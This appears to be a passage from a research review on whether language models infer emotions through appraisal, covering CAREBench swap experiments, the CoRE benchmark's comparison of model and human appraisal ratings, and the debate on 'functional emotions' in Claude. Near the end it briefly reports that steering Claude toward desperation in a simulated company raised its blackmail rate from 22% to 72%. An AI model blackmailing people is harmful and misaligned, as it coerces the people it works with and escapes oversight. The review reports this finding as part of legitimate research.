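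| Reader | Negative emotions | Positive emotions | Error in appraisal ratings | Appraisal ratings' response to the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.564 | 0.615 | 0.389 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.639 | 0.490 | 0.357 | Moderate to strong |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.630 | 0.556 | 0.365 | Moderate to strong |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.430 | Moderate to strong |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.450 | 0.395 | Weaker |
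| PsyLLM | 0.593 | 0.441 | 0.349 | Weaker |
| EmoLLaMA 13B | 0.532 | 0.224 | 0.443 | Near zero |

Llama was almost as good as Qwen at naming negative emotions, but its ratings and predicted negative emotions followed the swapped explanations less closely than Qwen's did. PsyLLM, a model trained on counselling dialogues, rated appraisals most accurately but still responded weakly to the swap. Good emotion prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is sensitive to appraisals.

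One likely reason is that the accounts often say how the narrator felt. For example, a basketball fan whose team has lost writes that he felt upset and frustrated. A model can pick the right label from these words without using information about who was responsible or what the fan had expected. Adding the narrator's explanation to the account improved all six models' appraisal ratings. It also raised most models' F1 scores for labels when the researchers pooled all the accounts, but it hardly changed the average score per account, which the table shows.

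Congruence had the clearest effects. Of all the dimensions, it correlated most strongly with the strength of positive and negative feelings, and congruence and general relevance were among the strongest dimensions for emotion labels. Positive labels were less affected than negative ones in every model. All six models were worse than human observers at identifying positive emotions from the accounts alone, and tended to miss hope, gratitude and inspiration.

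When the models read only the accounts, they had the most difficulty with accountability, control and certainty. Sun and colleagues compare this with child development, in which children seem to grasp relevance and congruence before control and accountability. This pattern fits the results on broken promises, where the models used goals more reliably than responsibility. It also suggests that the models are better at telling good feelings from bad ones than at telling guilt from anger.

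As the paper describes the swap, the observer's whole explanation replaces the narrator's, so several appraisals can change at once. An effect that seems to come from control could therefore be due to congruence. Explanations can also contain emotional language. When an airline cancelled a family's flight to Disneyland, one observer called it "a massive disappointment", which strongly hints at the emotion. The researchers say their results show sensitivity to appraisal information but do not prove causal reasoning.

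They also had the models write their own explanations and then use them to predict emotions. Scores for negative labels fell in all six models, by 0.017 to 0.103. Claude, for instance, tended to add feelings that the narrator hadn't mentioned, such as being "completely powerless" while watching a basketball game. If a model inferred emotions from correct appraisals, writing those appraisals down should not make its answers worse. But the appraisals it writes may differ from any it uses when it answers directly.

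In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, written reasoning raised agreement with people by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Their stories state what the person wants and believes, so the model only has to combine them. The CAREBench models had to infer the narrator's view, and any mistakes carried over to their judgments of the emotion.

### When a belief is false

None of these studies tests whether models base the emotions they infer on a character's false beliefs. Amy may be wrong about how much influence she has, but readers can't tell from the story. Yongsatianchot and colleagues cite work by Michal Kosinski in which two OpenAI models solved most standard false-belief tasks. In those tasks, a model typically has to identify what someone thinks or will do, which it could do correctly without connecting the belief to a feeling.

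The story about Ben, who misread the score of a final, could be adapted to fill this gap. The texts would be as short as "Ben's team won, but he thinks it lost", and swapping "won" and "lost" would reverse the situation while keeping the same words.

| Result | Ben thinks his team | Ben should be | Answer based on the result alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | Won | Happy | Happy |
| Won | Lost | Unhappy | Happy |
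| Lost | Won | Happy | Unhappy |
| Lost | Lost | Unhappy | Unhappy |

A model that ignores Ben's belief would get half the cases right. But a model could get all four right with a simple rule that links the last verb to an emotion, so the test also needs a version in which Ben wants his team to lose, perhaps because he has bet against it. This reverses all the correct answers. To get all eight cases right, a model must compare what Ben wants with what he believes has happened.

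### Could a model succeed by recall?

A model may do well on a familiar story because it saw that story, or many like it, during training. Skerry and Saxe published their study in 2015, and the payoffs in "Split or Steal" are well known. Tak and Gratch suggest that GPT-4 may be especially good at stereotypical situations.

Answer keys based on theory add to the problem. Textbooks explain that people feel angry when someone else is to blame, and a model that has learned this can give the expected answer even if it never uses the principle when reading an ordinary story. Such keys can also penalise a model for answering as people do. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, the predicted outcomes for regret all have the character keeping his promise. But in Houlihan and colleagues' study, where a player whose opponent stole won nothing either way, observers predicted more regret if the player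 had also stolen than if the player had split. Gandhi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their stories about safety and expectations. Individual people agreed with the majority on 69.4% of the emotion questions, but the theory's predictions matched people's answers on only 41.5%, so the researchers scored the models against the majority's answers.

Using new stories only partly rules out memorisation. A model can't have memorised stories that researchers wrote or collected after its training ended, but the plots may still resemble ones in its training data, especially if a language model wrote the stories. Making minimal changes to a story is a better safeguard. Having memorised a story about a college application doesn't help a model predict whether Amy is happy, because swapping the two colleges changes the answer.

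If a model can work out what counts as "what she wants" in an unfamiliar story, and change its answer when what she wants changes, it has more than a memory of similar stories. It could still be relying on a memorised general pattern, in which people who get what they want are happy, but applying a general pattern to a new case is a large part of using a theory. The objection that the model has only memorised a pattern is stronger for items that state the appraisal outright, because "unfair" and "angry" occur together so often that a model could link them without using any information about what happened, as Gemma seems to have done.

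## How models' appraisals compare with people's

If models rely on stock associations, such as the one between "unfair" and "angry", they should appraise different situations more uniformly than people do. *Do Machines Think Emotionally?* (Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoRE, a set of test questions that allows this comparison. The latest version of the paper, retitled *Too Categorical to be Human*, adds people's ratings and newer models, and finds that models' appraisals separate emotions far more sharply than people's do.

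### Rating 270 situations

CoRE contains 270 everyday situations, with between 14 and 25 for each of 15 emotions. GPT-4o wrote most of them, and human reviewers replaced or removed those that fitted their emotion badly. The instructions name the emotion and tell the reader to imagine having felt it in that situation. The reader then rates 17 appraisals adapted from Smith and Ellsworth's dimensions, such as how responsible they felt for what happened.

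Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek R1, answered the appraisal questions. The researchers asked each question separately, so a model couldn't adjust an answer to fit its previous ones. They recruited 72 people in the United States to rate 30 situations each, and kept the ratings from the 41 who passed the attention checks and answered enough questions. On average, 3.7 people rated each situation.

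Tak and colleagues gave a model a situation and asked for the emotion. In CoRE, the model receives both the situation and the emotion and has to provide the appraisals, so CoRE mainly tests reasoning from emotions to appraisals.

### Distances between and within emotions

The 17 ratings of a situation define a point in a space with 17 dimensions, and all the situations for one emotion form a cloud of points. To compare two clouds, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. For two clouds of $n$ points each, it is

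$$W_2(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_{\pi}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - y_{\pi(i)}\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi$ is a way of pairing the points, and the minimum picks the pairing that requires the least movement. Suppose there were only one scale, self-responsibility, with two guilt situations rated 9 and 10 and two anger situations rated 2 and 3. The best pairing moves each point by 7, so the distance is 7.

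The between-emotion distance is the average over all 105 pairs of emotions. For the within-emotion distance, the researchers split each emotion's situations into two random halves and measured the distance between the halves. For guilt, this distance would be zero if every situation received the same ratings, and it grows as the ratings diverge.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between emotions | 4.65 | 5.31 to 5.44 |
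| Distance within an emotion | 3.60 | 2.15 to 2.80 |
| Between divided by within | 1.29 | 1.90 to 2.53 |
| Identifying the emotion from appraisals (macro-F1) | 0.26 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Effective number of dimensions used per pair of emotions | 9.1 | 2.8 to 4.0 |
| Match between stated and actual distinguishing dimensions | 0.06 | 0.24 to 0.55 |

Models place different emotions only about 15% further apart than people do, but their ratings vary 22% to 40% less within an emotion. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that each dimension had the same total variation, so less variation within emotions leaves more between them. The main finding is therefore that models rate situations involving the same emotion, such as guilt, more alike than people do.

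### Identifying emotions from appraisals

The macro-F1 scores in the table measure how well a simple classifier identified the emotion from a situation's 17 ratings. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for the 15 emotions, and guessing would give about 0.07. With people's ratings, the classifier labelled half of the disgust situations as contempt and 47% of the shame situations as guilt. With models' ratings, it made these mistakes 17% and 23% of the time.

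Each model rated each situation only once, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising repeated ratings, as one might have in Tak and Gratch's study of GPT-4. But human ratings scored higher than 0.26 with Skerry and Saxe's longer list of event features, so the low score in CoRE may partly reflect its questions and its small number of raters.

The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each pair of emotions and measured how much it relied on each appraisal dimension. Pleasantness was usually the most important for both people and models. Of the 840 classifiers trained on models' ratings, 154 relied on a single dimension, whether pleasantness or another, but none of those trained on people's ratings did. Noise in people's ratings could explain this difference, because a classifier has to combine many weak clues when ratings are noisy, whereas one clean rating may be enough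 to separate happiness from shame. The result therefore doesn't show that people think about emotions in nine dimensions.

People and models also rated how important each appraisal was for distinguishing two emotions. The researchers compared these statements with how well each appraisal $d$ separated emotions $A$ and $B$ in the earlier ratings:

$$\lvert\delta_d\rvert = \lvert P(A_d > B_d) - P(A_d < B_d)\rvert.$$

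This measure is 1 if every rating for one emotion is higher than every rating for the other, and 0 if neither tends to be higher. The models' stated and actual rankings of the appraisals correlated at up to 0.55 on average, while the correlation for people was indistinguishable from zero. The test left out pairs that one obvious appraisal separates, such as happiness and anger. People would probably have done better on those pairs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't claim to know why people's stated and actual rankings didn't match, but they mention that people may lack insight into how they make such judgements.

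People and models differed most on agency. In the models' ratings, emotions that differ in who is responsible were 1.11 to 1.19 times as far apart as emotions that don't. In people's ratings, the ratio was 1.06, which could be due to chance. The models' result is surprising because they hardly used stated responsibility in the stories about broken promises. The two tasks run in opposite directions, which may explain the discrepancy. A model that reads the word "guilt" can report high self-responsibility because the two go together, even if it makes little use of responsibility when inferring an emotion from a story.

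### Too few raters

With fewer than four people per situation, random disagreement can make people's appraisals look more varied than they are. The averaged ratings had a reliability of only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. To estimate what a very large panel would have produced, the researchers recalculated the within-emotion distance using between one and five raters per situation and fitted the formula

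$$W_{\text{within}}^2(k) = 11.17 + \frac{8.09}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of raters. As $k$ grows, the second term vanishes and the distance approaches $\sqrt{11.17}$, or 3.34. They also tried the opposite correction, adding as much random error to the models' ratings as they estimated in the human averages. These are the resulting ratios of between-emotion to within-emotion distance, along with those from a check described below:

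| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 1.29 | 1.90 to 2.53 |
| Estimate for unlimited human raters | 1.39 | 1.90 to 2.53 |
| Error added to models' ratings | 1.29 | 1.51 to 1.80 |
| Emotion not named to models | About 1.31 | 1.47 to 2.01 |

Noise therefore explains only part of the difference. Adding error also lowered the models' macro-F1 scores to between 0.52 and 0.69, still at least twice people's score.

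The reply is weaker for the match between stated and actual reasons, because the researchers added error to the models' appraisal ratings but not to their statements about which appraisals matter. People's statements were averages of about five answers per pair of emotions, so noise in those answers could also have lowered the correlation.

People also disagreed in consistent ways, which complicates the comparison. The way a person's ratings differed from everyone else's in one half of their situations correlated at 0.66 with the way they differed in the other half. A model is more like one person than like a panel, but no person rated all 270 situations. Some individuals may be nearly as uniform as a model, each in their own way.

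### Naming the emotion

Models might give uniform ratings because the prompt includes the emotion label. When the researchers removed the label, the models' ratings varied more within emotions and differed less between them. For most models, the ratio of between-emotion to within-emotion variation moved at least halfway toward people's. Every model still separated emotions more sharply than people did, even though the people had seen the labels.

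Without the label, a model may also appraise a different emotion from the intended one. Another language model judged that the answers described the intended emotion in only 53% of cases on average. The models never described contempt, and often described frustration when the label was a different emotion. For the situations that models interpreted as intended, the ratios were 1.51 to 1.85, compared with 1.24 to 1.33 for people on the same situations.

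The label therefore causes much of the uniformity, which suggests that a model given an emotion partly fits its appraisals to that emotion. The researchers corrected for noise and for labels separately, and the two corrections address different problems. Applying both might leave little difference for QwQ 32B, whose ratio falls from 1.90 to about 1.5 with either one alone.

### Ratings and hidden states

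A model's hidden states may contain distinctions that don't appear in its ratings, which are answers to questions. For example, changing the dose of Tylenol in a prompt changed how active Claude's emotion vectors were. A model's hidden states could similarly reflect the details of every guilt situation even if its ratings followed a standard profile for guilt. Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose ratings because they can collect them in the same way from people and models, and they limit their claims to "behavioral representations".

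They also tested six stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers have published its intermediate versions. They took each version's rating to be the point on the scale to which it gave the highest probability, rather than a number it wrote. This avoids penalising early versions for not following instructions.

Variation within emotions was below the human level at every stage of training. The distance between emotions also started below the human level, and it changed most during a middle stage of training on material rich in reasoning. Later training to follow instructions and suit users' preferences made the model's answers more decisive but barely changed either measure. The low variation within emotions therefore doesn't seem to come from training the model to be an assistant. At the earliest stage, though, low values on both measures may only mean that the model gave similar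 ratings to everything.

The researchers also asked models about another person's emotions, which made the emotions even more distinct. This matters because most of the other studies are about other people's emotions. Telling a model that it was from Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark, Japan or the United States made no detectable difference. Giving it a personality increased the variation within emotions, but mostly moved its ratings further from people's.

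### A strict theory or a stereotype

A model could produce uniform appraisals by strictly applying a simple theory of emotion. If the theory defines guilt as having done something bad, the model should report low pleasantness and high self-responsibility for every guilt situation. Its stated reasons would also match its ratings, since both would come from the same theory. If this explanation is right, people seem less consistent because they apply their theory loosely or because personal experience also influences their answers.

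The uniformity could equally come from stereotypes in text. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that many people write about an emotion but mostly describe the same typical causes. A model could learn one standard set of appraisals for guilt and report it in every situation, like someone who knows only the prototype of a great-grandmother. Its stated reasons would match its ratings in this case too, because both would draw on the same associations.

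Two results suggest that the models learned stereotypes. Models from different companies agreed with one another more than random groups of people did, with an average concordance of 0.895 against 0.617. A concordance of 1 means that all members of a group rank the appraisals of an emotion in the same order. Models from the same company were not noticeably more alike, which suggests that the agreement comes from training text that all the models share. But if that text contains a common theory of emotion, the models could all have learned the theory instead.

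In the other result, the models' appraisals had an average correlation of 0.69 with the links that Yeo and Ong found when they pooled earlier studies of people. People's correlations averaged about 0.75 across 12 emotions, ranging from 0.30 for boredom to 0.997 for hope. The two averages may not be strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that models follow appraisal theory more faithfully than people do, even though models are more uniform.

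A better test would look at differences between situations that involve the same emotion. Someone who feels guilty about forgetting a friend's birthday is responsible for the lapse. Someone who feels guilty about surviving an accident that killed a friend may not be responsible for anything. A theory should assign them different degrees of responsibility, while a stereotype of guilt would make both high. For situation $s$ and appraisal $d$, one can subtract the average rating for the emotion,

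$$\tilde r_{s,d} = r_{s,d} - \bar r_{e(s),d},$$

and check whether what remains correlates between models and people. If it does, the models respond to the particulars of a situation, even if less strongly than people. If it doesn't, they are probably reporting a standard profile. Houlihan and colleagues' model of "Split or Steal" faced a similar test when it had to predict how emotions would differ between players in the same situation.

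Researchers could also pair a situation with an unexpected emotion. Suppose Karim wins a prize and feels guilty. Someone using a theory of emotion would look for an explanation, such as a colleague who deserved the prize more, and adjust only the appraisals it affects. They would have no reason to change their judgment of how certain Karim was about what had happened. Someone relying on a stereotype would give Karim all the appraisals typical of guilt, including its usual level of certainty.

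### What people's appraisal reports record

People's ratings may themselves reflect beliefs about emotions more than the causes of actual feelings. In most appraisal studies, people recall an event or imagine themselves in a story. The psychologists Brian Parkinson and Antony Manstead argued in the early 1990s that the answers show how people use language to describe and justify emotions, but reveal little about how emotions arise at the time.

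They gave several reasons why reading a story is a poor model of emotional life. A reader learns about the situation through words and observes it from outside, whereas people in real situations take part in them and respond to one another. During an argument, a man may become angry at his sister's tone and interruptions before he has decided who is to blame. When he describes the argument later, he says he was angry because she was being unfair.

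Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore proposed in 2002 that how people report emotions depends on what information they can still access. People can report a current feeling directly, but as the details of an episode fade, they rely more on general beliefs about how such situations make people feel. Someone imagining a situation has no episode to remember, so the answers in CoRE are especially likely to depend on these beliefs.

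In a later commentary in *Emotion Review*, Parkinson accepts that working out what an event means can steer an emotion, but doubts that emotions usually arise this way. He says that theorists who assume appraisal drives every emotion end up either stretching the word "appraisal" to cover other causes or narrowing the word "emotion". Experiments on remembered anger and guilt give his doubt some support. The appraisals people reported for reasonable anger or guilt could be very similar to those for occasions when they had blamed someone but felt almost nothing. Unreasonable anger and guilt had different appraisal profiles, so anger doesn't always follow the usual appraisals.

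If these critics are right, crowd-enVENT and CoRE record people's intuitive theory of emotion. This would be a smaller problem for research on models than for research on emotion. People who hold the theory also write stories in which characters get angry because someone has wronged them, so models could learn the theory from text. A model that matched people's ratings might then have learned what people believe about emotions, but the match would not show that it had learned how emotions actually arise.

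However, the CoRE results don't fit the most extreme version of the doubt, that ratings record only beliefs everyone shares. If that were true, people's answers should be about as uniform as the models', but they vary more. Some of the extra variation is noise, but the rest suggests that people also draw on the details of the situation, their own experience or beliefs that differ from person to person.

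### Representing an emotion and having one

A model could understand people's theory of emotion perfectly without having emotions, a distinction Goldenberg and Gross (2026) make in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, their response to Sofroniew and colleagues' work on Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues also reported that the emotion vectors affect what Claude does. In a simulated company, steering it towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. They describe Claude as having "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as a person would under the influence of an emotion, but they do not claim that it feels anything.

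Goldenberg and Gross reply that emotions have two main functions, which are to help a person interpret a situation through appraisal and to reorganise how the person deals with it. When someone is frightened, their attention narrows, they decide faster and prepare to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see partial evidence of the interpretive function in Claude, since its emotion vectors respond to context, but they find no such reorganisation. In their view, Claude's emotion vectors affect its output in the same way as any other information in the prompt, and the findings show that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts.

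They also object that Claude has a single, consistent vector for fear, whereas brain activity during fear varies between people and occasions. The vector is weak evidence of consistency, because it is an average over many stories and would exist however much those stories differed. CoRE provides more direct evidence, because it measures variation between situations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite Goldenberg and Gross and argue that models lose some human variability even when only interpreting emotions.

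The claim that nothing in Claude gets reorganised rests mostly on Goldenberg and Gross's point that the model goes through the same fixed sequence of computations for every token. But how strongly a model attends to each earlier token depends on its hidden states, so an emotion vector could in principle narrow the model's attention to threatening words and keep it there. Goldenberg and Gross say that they would accept lasting changes of this kind, across several parts of a system, as evidence that it has emotions. They don't require a body or conscious feeling, and are willing to attribute fear to a group of people whose collective attention narrows in response to a threat.
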